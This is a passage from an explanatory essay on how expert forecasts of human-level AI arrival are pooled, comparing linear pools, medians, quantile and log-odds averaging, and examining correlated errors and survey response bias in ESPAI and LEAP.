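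Using the median avoids the choice between combining probabilities and combining years. If most forecasters reach 30% before 2040, the median probability for 2040 is above 30%, and the median year for reaching 30% is before 2040. Adamczewski suspected that the two methods always agree but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already shown that they do under certain conditions.

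### How the survey team arrived at 2047

The 2047 figure for HLMI comes from a linear pool. Grace and colleagues produced it in four steps:

1. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. A typical set from the format that asks for years would be a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. It used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero in the year of the survey and has a long tail into the future. Two adjustable numbers set its shape and its time scale, and the team chose the pair that made the squared differences between the curve and the person's stated probabilities as small as possible.
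3. For each future year, the team took the mean of everyone's fitted probabilities, with equal weight for the two question formats.
4. The team read off the year in which this pooled curve crosses 50%.

The 2047 figure means that respondents' fitted probabilities of HLMI by that year have a mean of 50%. That would be true if everyone gave it a 50% chance, or if half gave it 95% and the other half 5%. The procedure does not identify a median expert, so describing 2047 as the median expert's year is misleading.

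For HLMI, the confusion matters little at the 50% mark, where Adamczewski found that taking medians gives a very similar year. It matters more for earlier dates. If one person in a group of ten is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2027 and the other nine see no chance of it, the linear pool gives a 10% chance and the median gives zero. The survey's "10% by 2027" could therefore mean that many respondents thought it slightly possible or that a few were nearly certain.

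The raw answers from people who supplied probabilities show how much this matters, before anyone has fitted a curve:

| Chance of arrival | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Within 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 55% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

A government that wanted to know the chance of full automation by 2043 could cite the same respondents for 12% or for 2%.

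### What changes when the method changes

In a December 2024 AI Impacts report, Adamczewski tested which of the survey team's choices affect the result. He replaced the gamma curves, took the median of the probabilities instead of their mean, and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Forecast | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, survey team's method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, survey team's method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
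| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the 50% year for FAOL at 2110, where the survey paper has 2116.)

The curve fitting made almost no difference, although it had looked like the weakest step. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. When it fits badly, it tends to match two of them and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%.

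Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He then tried a fitting criterion that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, several other families of curves, and a flexible curve that passes through all three points exactly. None dramatically changed the pooled result. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst-fitting point was never the one at 50%.

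Using the median instead of the mean had a large effect. The median curve starts lower than the mean curve, later overtakes it, and always gives a more confident forecast. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities, and a few high ones pulled the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Most considered FAOL nearly certain by 2500, and the remaining sceptics kept the mean below the median.

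Those sceptics explain the 80% year of 2843. If a quarter of a group thinks machines will never do every job, the linear pool can't rise above 75%, however certain everybody else is. The median would ignore that quarter. Neither treatment is obviously right, and Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it largely because it gives the same answer in both directions.

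Most of the 26-year shift from 2047 to his 2073 comes from adding the later FAOL answers, because his method hardly changes the 50% year when he keeps HLMI and FAOL apart. His 2073 is therefore not a corrected version of 2047. The distance from the 20% year to the 80% year shrinks from 79 years for HLMI to 55 for the merged forecast, even though the merged group disagrees more, because the median discards the most extreme views.

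Adamczewski is much more confident about another change, showing how far apart the individual forecasts are. In his merged data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation anywhere from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The narrow band around the pooled curve in the survey team's graph shows only how precisely the sample estimates the mean, though a casual reader might take it for this range of opinion. The band narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before.

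### The dispute over quantile averaging

Horizontal averaging has serious defenders, who start from a known defect of the linear pool. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that even if every forecaster in a group is calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, averaging their probabilities produces a forecast that is too wide and no longer calibrated. Each forecaster has already allowed for their own uncertainty, and the pool adds the disagreement between them.

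Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two methods on professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth and inflation. They show that the two averages always have the same mean, but the quantile average is narrower. The quantile average also beat the probability average, known as the linear pool, on this data, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, attributes part of the advantage to the shape of the quantile average, which puts less probability on extreme outcomes.

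Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, argues that this narrowness is often unjustified. He works out where it comes from, using the variance, a standard measure of spread:

- Variance of the linear pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.
- Variance of the quantile average ≤ average of the individual variances.

Disagreement between forecasters therefore widens the linear pool but does not widen the quantile average. In the example where one forecaster expects AI in the 2030s and the other expects it between 2060 and 2080, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 18 years for the linear pool and just over 4 years for the quantile average. The quantile average would be equally narrow if the second forecaster's range were 2960 to 2980.

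Cooke tested the methods on 49 studies in which a total of 530 experts had answered 580 questions from their own fields, all with known answers. For each study, he tested whether the true values were plausible if the pooled forecast's probabilities were correct. At the usual 5% significance level, the linear pool failed in 2 studies and the quantile average failed in 28, including 15 where it failed even at the 0.1% level. The quantile average gave more informative ranges, but they missed the true values far too often.

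Averaging the experts' medians also gave worse point forecasts than taking the median of the linear pool. The geometric mean of the errors was 63% of the true value for the averaged medians and 43% for the linear pool. The arithmetic mean was about 1,470 times the true value for the averaged medians and 3.8 times for the linear pool, which suggests that a few enormous answers dominated the result, as they did in the ESPAI dates.

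Differences between the forecasters help reconcile the two sets of results. Professional economists predicting growth and inflation see much the same recent figures. Cooke's experts sometimes gave ranges that didn't overlap at all, and only 26% of them would have passed his calibration test individually. When individuals are overconfident, averaging their quantiles can leave the group overconfident too.

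AI timelines are much more like Cooke's cases. Forecasters disagree by decades, and the pooled forecast needs to reflect that. Some also answer "never", which quantile averaging can't handle. Cooke considers quantile averaging appropriate for interpolation, such as using forecasts of how widely a pollutant has spread 10 and 20 kilometres downwind to estimate its spread at 15 kilometres. But two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive aren't describing neighbouring points on a scale, so there is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them.

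Some methods are compromises. *Angular Combining* proposes averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and Taylor and Meng describe trimmed pools, which control the spread by dropping some of the forecasts. Each method adds a setting that the analyst has to choose, and there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to learn the best one.

### The dispute over averaging odds

People who prefer the geometric mean of odds think the linear pool throws away information. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%. If the first says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the linear pool only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the first forecaster has good grounds for such a low number, the geometric mean is better.

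A more technical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated before or after pooling. Suppose new evidence should double everyone's odds of AI by 2040. The forecasters who said 80%, 30% and 1% would move to about 89%, 46% and 2%, and the linear pool of these is 46%. But if an analyst pools first, getting 37%, and then doubles the odds, the result is 54%. The geometric mean of odds gives 34% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, meaning that the pooled forecast responds to shared evidence as a single rational person would.

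In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider people who have different evidence. Two people start with the same open mind about whether a coin is biased. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. The linear pool of their opinions has two humps, near 30% and 70%, and little in the middle, where the truth probably lies. The geometric pool has one hump at 50%, as though they had seen only 50 heads in 100 tosses. The hump is in about the right place, but the pool loses half of the evidence, and with fifty people it would lose 98%. Pettigrew and Weisberg call the overall case for geometric pooling "a mixed bag".

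The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* criticizes the rule more directly. (Averaging log odds means taking the geometric mean of odds.) One of its objections is that the pooled probabilities don't add up to 100%. In its example, applied here to timelines, three forecasters divide the future into "before 2040", "2040 to 2060" and "later or never". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. No period has any advantage, so each should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, which leaves more than 2% unaccounted for.

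Pooling the cumulative curve instead makes the total 100%, but the middle period then gets 35% and the other two get 32.5% each, for no good reason. An analyst could also rescale the numbers to add up to 100%. The post's author replied in the comments that the probability of arrival before 2040 would then depend on which other periods the survey happened to ask about.

The other main objection starts from a different picture of the experts. Suppose one of them has the right model of AI progress, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which one is right. The laws of probability then require a weighted linear pool:

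P(arrival by t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Here wᵢ is the chance that forecaster i is the one with the right model. If the three forecasters who said 80%, 30% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the answer is 37%, which no other rule gives.

The choice of average can also affect decisions. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AI by 2040 at 80%, 30% and 1%, which gives a linear pool of 37%. If a safeguard is worth having at 37%, it should still be worth having after the most sceptical forecaster lowers their estimate from 1% to one in a million. The linear pool barely moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 21% to about 1%, which could be enough to cancel the safeguard even though the other two forecasts haven't changed.

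The linear pool can go wrong in the same way at the other end. One commenter on the post imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in a hundred, high enough to make buying many tickets seem worthwhile. Other commenters report that the median and the geometric mean of odds consistently beat the linear pool on resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions. That is the best practical evidence for those rules, but it comes from regular forecasters whose predictions are scored, and most respondents to AGI surveys lack that practice.

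Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds to the ESPAI data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled probability zero, and having both a 0% and a 100% in the group leaves it undefined. An analyst can raise answers below some floor to that floor and lower very high answers to a matching ceiling, but the choice of limits then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the linear pool roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with limits at 10% and 90%. For the three forecasters above, raising the sceptic's 1% to 10% gives a geometric mean of odds of about 37%, which is also close to their linear pool.

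### Which rule suits AI timelines

These disputes are partly about how much weight to give extreme answers. Few ESPAI respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI will arrive, so a 0% from one of them doesn't necessarily reflect overwhelming evidence. Forecasters also interpret much of the same public evidence differently. Some extrapolate trends in computing power, while others start from how rarely technology has transformed the economy, and these approaches can't all be right. This is close to the situation in which the linear pool is correct. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense for a small panel of careful forecasters who have heard each other's arguments.

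Epoch AI used both rules in an older review of the timeline literature, with forecasts from around 2022. The review covered five formal models, which derive a date from explicit assumptions, and five forecasts based on judgment. Epoch combined the models in a linear pool because they start from different assumptions, and each model's weight can stand for the chance that its assumptions hold. It combined the judgments with the geometric mean of odds because those forecasters had already tried to take everything into account. The combined probability reached 50% in 2089 for the models and in 2045 for the judgments.

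The 44-year gap comes mainly from differences between the forecasts, not from the rules used to average them. A linear pool of the five judgments, with Epoch AI's weights, gives a 57% chance by 2050, and so does the geometric mean of odds. The judgments each reach a 50% chance somewhere between 2039 and 2060, and when forecasts are this close together, the choice of rule makes little difference.

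The models' forecasts were much further apart. Half of the weight went to a model that uses a comparison with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and its 50% year was 2052. Most of the rest went to models that don't reach 50% until after 2100. The weighted median of the five 50% years is between 2052 and 2064, decades before the linear pool's 2089, and their weighted mean is later than 2100.

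The weights also mattered. They came from eight Epoch AI staff members, who gave the brain-based model weights ranging from 14% to 83%. The linear pool of the models gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 with the weights of the staff member who favored that model most, and about 16% with those of the one who favored it least. Epoch AI warned that the models' pooled dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method.

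For a large survey such as ESPAI, the linear pool is the most defensible of these rules, provided the survey team also publishes the median as a check. The choice of rule matters little when the two results are close, as they are at the 50% mark for HLMI. When they are far apart, as they are for FAOL, the pooled year mostly reflects how the analyst treated the most extreme forecasts, and a chart of the individual answers would be more useful.

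## When averaging cancels errors and when it does not

Averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too early and others are too late, so it helps less when forecasters share more of their error.

### Why an average often beats its members

Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, and three people had guessed 2030, 2040 and 2060. The mean of their guesses is a little after 2043, which is 8.3 years too late. Individually, they missed by 5, 5 and 25 years. An exact identity connects the squares of these errors:

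(error of the average)² = mean of the individual squared errors − spread of the guesses

The spread is the mean squared distance of the guesses from their own average. In the example, it is 225 − 155.6 = 69.4, or about 8.3 squared. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) call this identity the "diversity prediction theorem" in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*.

Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of the individuals. This holds for any set of guesses, including random ones. Some individuals can still be closer than the average, as the people who said 2030 and 2040 were here. But nobody knew beforehand whom to trust, and picking one of the three at random would have given an expected squared error of 225.

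The identity holds for every set of guesses, so it can't show that an average is close to the truth. If human-level AI arrives in 2100 instead, the same three people have a mean squared error of about 3,367, while the spread is still 155.6. All three guessed too early, so their errors don't cancel, and the average misses by almost 57 years, the same as the mean of their individual misses.

A wider spread doesn't by itself make the average more accurate either. Suppose a fourth person had guessed 2200 and AI arrives in 2035. The spread rises from about 156 to 4,719, but the mean squared error rises more, from 225 to 6,975, and the average is now off by 47.5 years. Adding people who think differently improves an average only if their errors offset the others' without being much larger.

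The spread is also the only part of the identity that anyone can calculate before human-level AI arrives. Researchers' dates differ by decades, so the squared error of the average date will be much smaller than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen researcher's date, but the average could still be off by five years or by fifty.

### How many independent forecasters a survey contains

Each person's error has a private part, which varies from person to person, and a part that everyone shares. Averaging shrinks only the private part. Suppose the private part has a standard deviation of 20 years and the shared part has a standard deviation of 10 years. In an average of 1,714 dates, one for each HLMI answer in the 2023 ESPAI, the private standard deviation falls to 20/√1,714, or about half a year, while the shared one stays at 10 years.

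Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express this loss as a number of forecasters. They show that a group whose errors are related provides only as much information as a smaller group whose errors are independent. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes how they find the size of that smaller group, by setting the two groups' error variances equal. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors all correlate with one another at ρ, the error variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's error. For m independent forecasters it is σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

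m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is the shared part of the variance divided by the total. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 10 years and the individual error has one of 20, ρ is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. The average of the 1,714 researchers' forecasts is then about as accurate as the average of five independent forecasts.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | 1,714 people are worth | Upper limit |
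|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,714 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, no matter how many people answer. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) also found the result surprising, and wrote *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to explain the intuition behind it.

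Economists' forecasts show the same pattern. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) analyzes the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists regularly predict figures such as growth and inflation. Averaging more forecasters' predictions improves accuracy, but the gain from each additional forecaster falls sharply. The paper derives this whole pattern from the average size of the errors and how strongly they depend on one another.

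Nobody knows the correlation for AI timelines, because estimating it would take many similar forecasts with known outcomes. Borrowing a figure from another field would be risky, since *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between experts differs widely from field to field. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the formula ignores differences in skill. But even with a correlation of 0.05, averaging the 1,714 researchers' forecasts would cancel only about as much error as averaging twenty independent ones.

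The 17-year gap between ESPAI's two question formats is direct evidence of a large shared error. At least one format must have shifted the answers of the respondents who saw it in the same direction. Surveying ten times as many people would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have closed it.

A narrow confidence interval around a survey's average is therefore weak evidence that the average is right. In the example with errors of 10 and 20 years, the usual 95% interval would extend about one year on either side of the average, yet the average would typically miss by ten years. If every AI researcher replied, the survey would have no sampling error, but the average would still contain any error they all share.

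### What AI forecasters have in common

AI forecasters draw on much of the same evidence. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the most common reason given by experts who thought this likely was a claim Demis Hassabis made that January. He said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half.

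Many of these experts also mentioned AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If a hundred people raise their forecasts because of one interview and two sets of test results, their average reflects three pieces of evidence. Any flaw in a test or exaggeration in the interview affects all hundred forecasts.

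News can also lead many forecasters to make the same error. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2059 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The change may have been justified, but if researchers overreacted or didn't move far enough, many of them probably made that mistake together.

A survey can itself introduce a shared error. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told panelists that the current figure was 2%. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who multiplied 2% by expected growth may all have started from about half the right number.

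*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar possibility about its survey of economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, respondents predicted economic changes with historical precedents. This may be because they relied too heavily on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

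The most important shared assumption is probably about whether present methods are enough to reach human level. Many LEAP experts who expected rapid progress pointed out that larger models, more data and more computing power had kept producing better systems. Others thought that even moderate progress would require a fundamentally new kind of AI. Everyone who extrapolated from the current approach will be too early if it stalls, and everyone who expected to need a replacement will be too late if it succeeds. A survey of this field may therefore contain only a handful of independent approaches to the question, however many people respond.

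### What happens when people see each other's answers

Forecasters also influence one another directly. Lorenz and his colleagues tested how this affects a crowd's accuracy in an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In each of twelve sessions, twelve students answered six questions about facts such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times in a row.

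On two questions, the students learned nothing about each other's guesses. On another two, they saw the group's mean after each round, and on the last two, they saw everyone's guesses from all previous rounds. The researchers varied which questions got which treatment. A guess earned four points if it was within 10% of the truth, two if it was within 20% and one if it was within 40%, so copying other people raised a student's score only if it brought the student closer to the right answer.

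Students who saw others' guesses moved their own much closer together, but the groups' collective error didn't fall significantly. It fell slightly, mainly when students saw the mean, and only some of the statistical tests supported even that small drop. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and the students became more confident. Guesses barely converged when students had no information about the others' guesses.

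The identity explains this, because if the spread shrinks while the error of the average stays the same, the average individual squared error must fall by as much as the spread does. Seeing other people's guesses made the typical student more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of the group's average. An AI researcher may therefore be sensible to look at Metaculus before answering a survey, but doing so adds little to the accuracy of the survey's average. Outsiders who see the experts agree might also trust them more than they should.

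The students shared errors even before they had seen any other guesses. Lorenz and his colleagues used the geometric mean to measure the crowd's judgment, because many students had trouble even with the order of magnitude. For all six questions, the geometric mean of the first guesses was 12% to 55% too low. For the length of the border, it was 338 kilometres, when the true length was 734. The geometric mean was still closer to the truth than the individual first guesses in 77.1% of cases. The ordinary mean was too high every time and was closer than the individual guesses in only 21.3% of cases.

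This experiment doesn't show that social influence always does harm. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simple mathematical model to reproduce the results of an earlier experiment, and finds that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. The Zurich students also saw only numbers, whereas AI researchers exchange data and arguments, which can correct a mistake as well as spread it.

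ESPAI and LEAP can't collect a first round of independent guesses, because their respondents have had years to read each other's forecasts. If respondents now agree more than they used to, they may have learned from the same good evidence or copied one another, and neither survey can show which.

### When a pooled forecast should be more extreme

When each forecaster knows something different, averaging creates the opposite problem, a forecast that is too cautious. Suppose three people all start by giving AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Each then learns a different, unrelated fact that doubles the odds, and raises their estimate to 67%. Their average is also 67%, but someone who knew all three facts would double the odds three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, and arrive at 89%.

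Moving a pooled forecast further from its starting point is called extremizing. On the log-odds scale, the rule is

adjusted forecast = starting point + d × (average forecast − starting point)

Setting d = 1 leaves the pooled forecast unchanged, and in the example d = 3 gives the correct 89%. But if all three people had read the same fact, 67% would already be correct. Baron and colleagues defended extremizing in 2014, arguing that forecasters have different information. The same year, Satopää and colleagues found that it improved pooled forecasts on geopolitical questions.

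An analyst rarely knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for a rule for combining forecasts that performs well even when the evidence is divided among the experts in the way that hurts the rule most. Their main restriction on how the evidence can be divided is that learning what more of the experts know must bring diminishing returns.

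*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that, under this condition, averaging does substantially better than trusting a random expert, and that multiplying the average's distance from the starting point by a constant factor gives an even better guarantee. For large groups, that factor is about 1.73, the square root of three. The proof covers estimates of quantities, so applying the method to log odds goes beyond what was proved. Doing so lowered the pooled forecast's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.111 on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

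The case for extremizing doesn't fit AI timelines well. Diminishing returns are a plausible assumption, but most of the evidence is public, and experts disagree mainly about what it means. One LEAP expert didn't believe that progress since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. Both are describing the same events, so combining their forecasts adds no new facts. Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform, and this could justify a modest adjustment to near-term forecasts.

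A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what the starting point should be. On Metaculus, an analyst can use the share of past questions that ended in "yes", but there is no such record for human-level AI. The pooled ESPAI forecast from 2023 gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. Extremizing it by a factor of 1.73 from a starting point of 50% lowers that to about 8%, while a starting point of 10% raises it to about 31%. An adjustment that can move a forecast this far in either direction is hard to justify, so ESPAI's pooled forecast is better left unadjusted.

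### When opinion splits into camps

An average is more meaningful when most experts hold roughly the same view and are unsure about it than when each is fairly sure and they contradict one another. Two recent studies split the variance of a linear pool into the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them to measure how much each contributes.

In the first three waves of LEAP, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among experts. One question was about the share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 that would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts gave central forecasts of 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

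Karger and colleagues found much less disagreement in economists' forecasts of the wider economy. Disagreement made up about 16% of the variance in forecasts of American economic growth in 2030. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labor force, it rose from 12% of the variance for 2030 to 40% for 2050.

The two studies covered different subjects, which probably explains much of the contrast. Growth and employment have long statistical records that keep most forecasts within a familiar range. Drugs discovered with AI and the arrival of human-level AI have no comparable record, so timeline forecasts probably resemble forecasts on the LEAP questions more. Neither study divides up the uncertainty about the date of AGI.

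The economists' answers also show that agreeing on a timeline might resolve little of their disagreement about economic growth. Karger and colleagues asked them to forecast growth under different speeds of AI progress and to estimate how likely each speed was. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about growth at a given speed accounted for 16.1%.

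The researchers point out that their scenarios combine very different abilities, including coding and household robotics. Two people could therefore imagine different machines while answering the same question. Even so, the result suggests that economists who agreed on the pace of AI progress would still disagree about its effects almost as much as they do now.

Variance alone can't show whether forecasters are split into camps. Two tight groups thirty years apart can produce the same variance as a smooth spread of opinion with most people in the middle. An analyst has to look at the individual answers to tell these apart. Adamczewski found two such camps in the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100. The HLMI answers also varied widely, but they did not split this sharply for any year he examined.

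When opinion is split like this, hardly anyone holds the average view. An average of 50% can still be a sensible probability for an outsider who doesn't know which camp is right. But reporting that the experts are undecided would be a mistake, because nearly all of them have made up their minds.

Averaging the camps' dates is harder to defend because the result can be a year that nobody expects. That happened in the earlier example, where one forecaster was certain human-level AI would arrive between 2030 and 2040 and the other was certain it would arrive between 2060 and 2080.

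A linear pool of the same two forecasts avoids this error, but its 50% year can change abruptly as time passes. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2035, half of the first forecaster's period has passed and the pool's 50% year has moved to 2065. If it still hasn't arrived by 2040, the 50% year is 2070. Someone who had planned around the original 50% year of 2040 would learn that it was wrong only as the date approached, even though one forecaster had said so from the beginning.

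## Who counts as an expert and how much each should count

Anyone who averages forecasts has to decide whose forecasts to include and how much each should count. LEAP's first three waves drew on 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. An average over all 399 people gives the experts 85% of the weight, while an average of the two groups' results gives them 50%. Either could be called equal weighting, but choosing one is still a judgment about how much the experts should count.

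### Three kinds of expertise

People who build AI systems know how the systems work, where they fail and what their colleagues plan to try next. People who study how technology spreads know how long companies take to reorganize around a new tool, or how long armies take to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and change tactics. Skilled forecasters can turn patchy evidence into well-calibrated probabilities, even on subjects they have only recently studied.

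How much each kind of expertise matters depends on how human-level AI is defined. HLMI and FAOL concern feasibility, so knowledge of AI should count for most. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale at a limited price, so some knowledge of economics matters too. A defence ministry that wants to know when a rival's forces will use such systems also needs people who understand how militaries adopt technology. None of LEAP's four categories of expert (computer science, economics, industry and policy) is specifically for people who buy or operate military equipment.

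More experienced AI researchers don't seem to forecast different dates for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. But they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

### What each group knows and what may bias it

Surveying published AI researchers avoids relying only on people who work on AGI. But 80,000 Hours points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish many papers without being good at judging trends across the field.

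Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, and 80,000 Hours counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though too optimistic. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate to impress investors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Such a forecast could still be right, but the incentive makes it weaker evidence, because a leader who privately expected a later date might say much the same in public.

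Economists and policy researchers know more about what happens once a capability exists. One LEAP expert argued that the economy may contain thousands of bottlenecks that will become visible only when everything around them speeds up, much as a boom in shipping would make a blockage in the Suez Canal more costly. Policy researchers may be a skewed sample, though. Some of those in LEAP work at organizations such as the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and people who think advanced AI is far off have less reason to work there.

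Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Their advantage lasted through several years of geopolitical questions, so it probably wasn't luck. They also spend a median of 90 minutes on each LEAP survey, about twice as long as the experts. But nobody has tested their skill on events decades away, and most of them are not AI specialists.

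Metaculus pools forecasts from a crowd rather than a panel of experts. Anyone can open an account and forecast the date of AGI, and nobody checks their qualifications or adjusts the sample to represent a particular profession. The pooled forecasts have a good record on near-term events, but this doesn't show that each contributor forecasts well. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer Metaculus's AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

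The Metaculus forecast can also move because new people join. In the year to February 2026, the dates by which it put the chance of AGI at 25% and 50% both moved two years later, and we can't tell from the headline figures how much of that shift came from people changing their minds.

### Who replied to the ESPAI survey

About 85% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted for their 2023 survey didn't take part. If people with strong views on AI were more likely to reply, the average would give their views too much weight.

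The survey team tried to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team sent at least four reminders. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one group of 5% of the addresses and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone. However, the emails linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what the questions were about.

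The team then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

These gaps matter only if the missing people would have given different dates. For most of the characteristics, the team found no significant link with forecasts of HLMI. The exception was the region where respondents took their first degree. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they made up about 39% of those who gave a region. If they too replied at 84% of the overall rate, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would make the combined date less than a year earlier.

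Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed enthusiasts or alarmists probably did not dominate the sample. The team reports no evidence of strong participation bias.

That is reassuring about the characteristics the team could look up, but the team couldn't look up nonrespondents' opinions. If the nonrespondents' average date were ten years later than the respondents', the average for everyone invited would be 8.5 years later than the survey's.

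LEAP has a similar problem and corrects for it with raking, a standard polling method that reweights respondents until the sample matches the invited population on several characteristics. Of its first respondents, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Correcting these and other imbalances barely changed the results, but raking assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who didn't.

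### The groups on the same questions

Experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions in LEAP, so their answers are directly comparable. The table gives each group's median answer to five of the questions. The AGI and software questions come from the spring 2026 wave, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the answers about ForecastBench, a test that compares AI's forecasting with superforecasters' results from 2024. The last two questions come from LEAP's first three waves.

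| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year when AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Driverless share of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
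| Share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 25% | 45% | 15% |

In all three questions about dates, superforecasters expected AI to advance sooner than the experts did, despite their reputation for being sceptical about AI. In the 2025 waves, they predicted less progress than experts in 26% of comparable forecasts and more in only 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. They may have changed their minds, since their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts' between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The questions also differ, and superforecasters seem more optimistic about AI's performance on tests than about the spread of driverless cars, although their answer about drugs doesn't fit that pattern.

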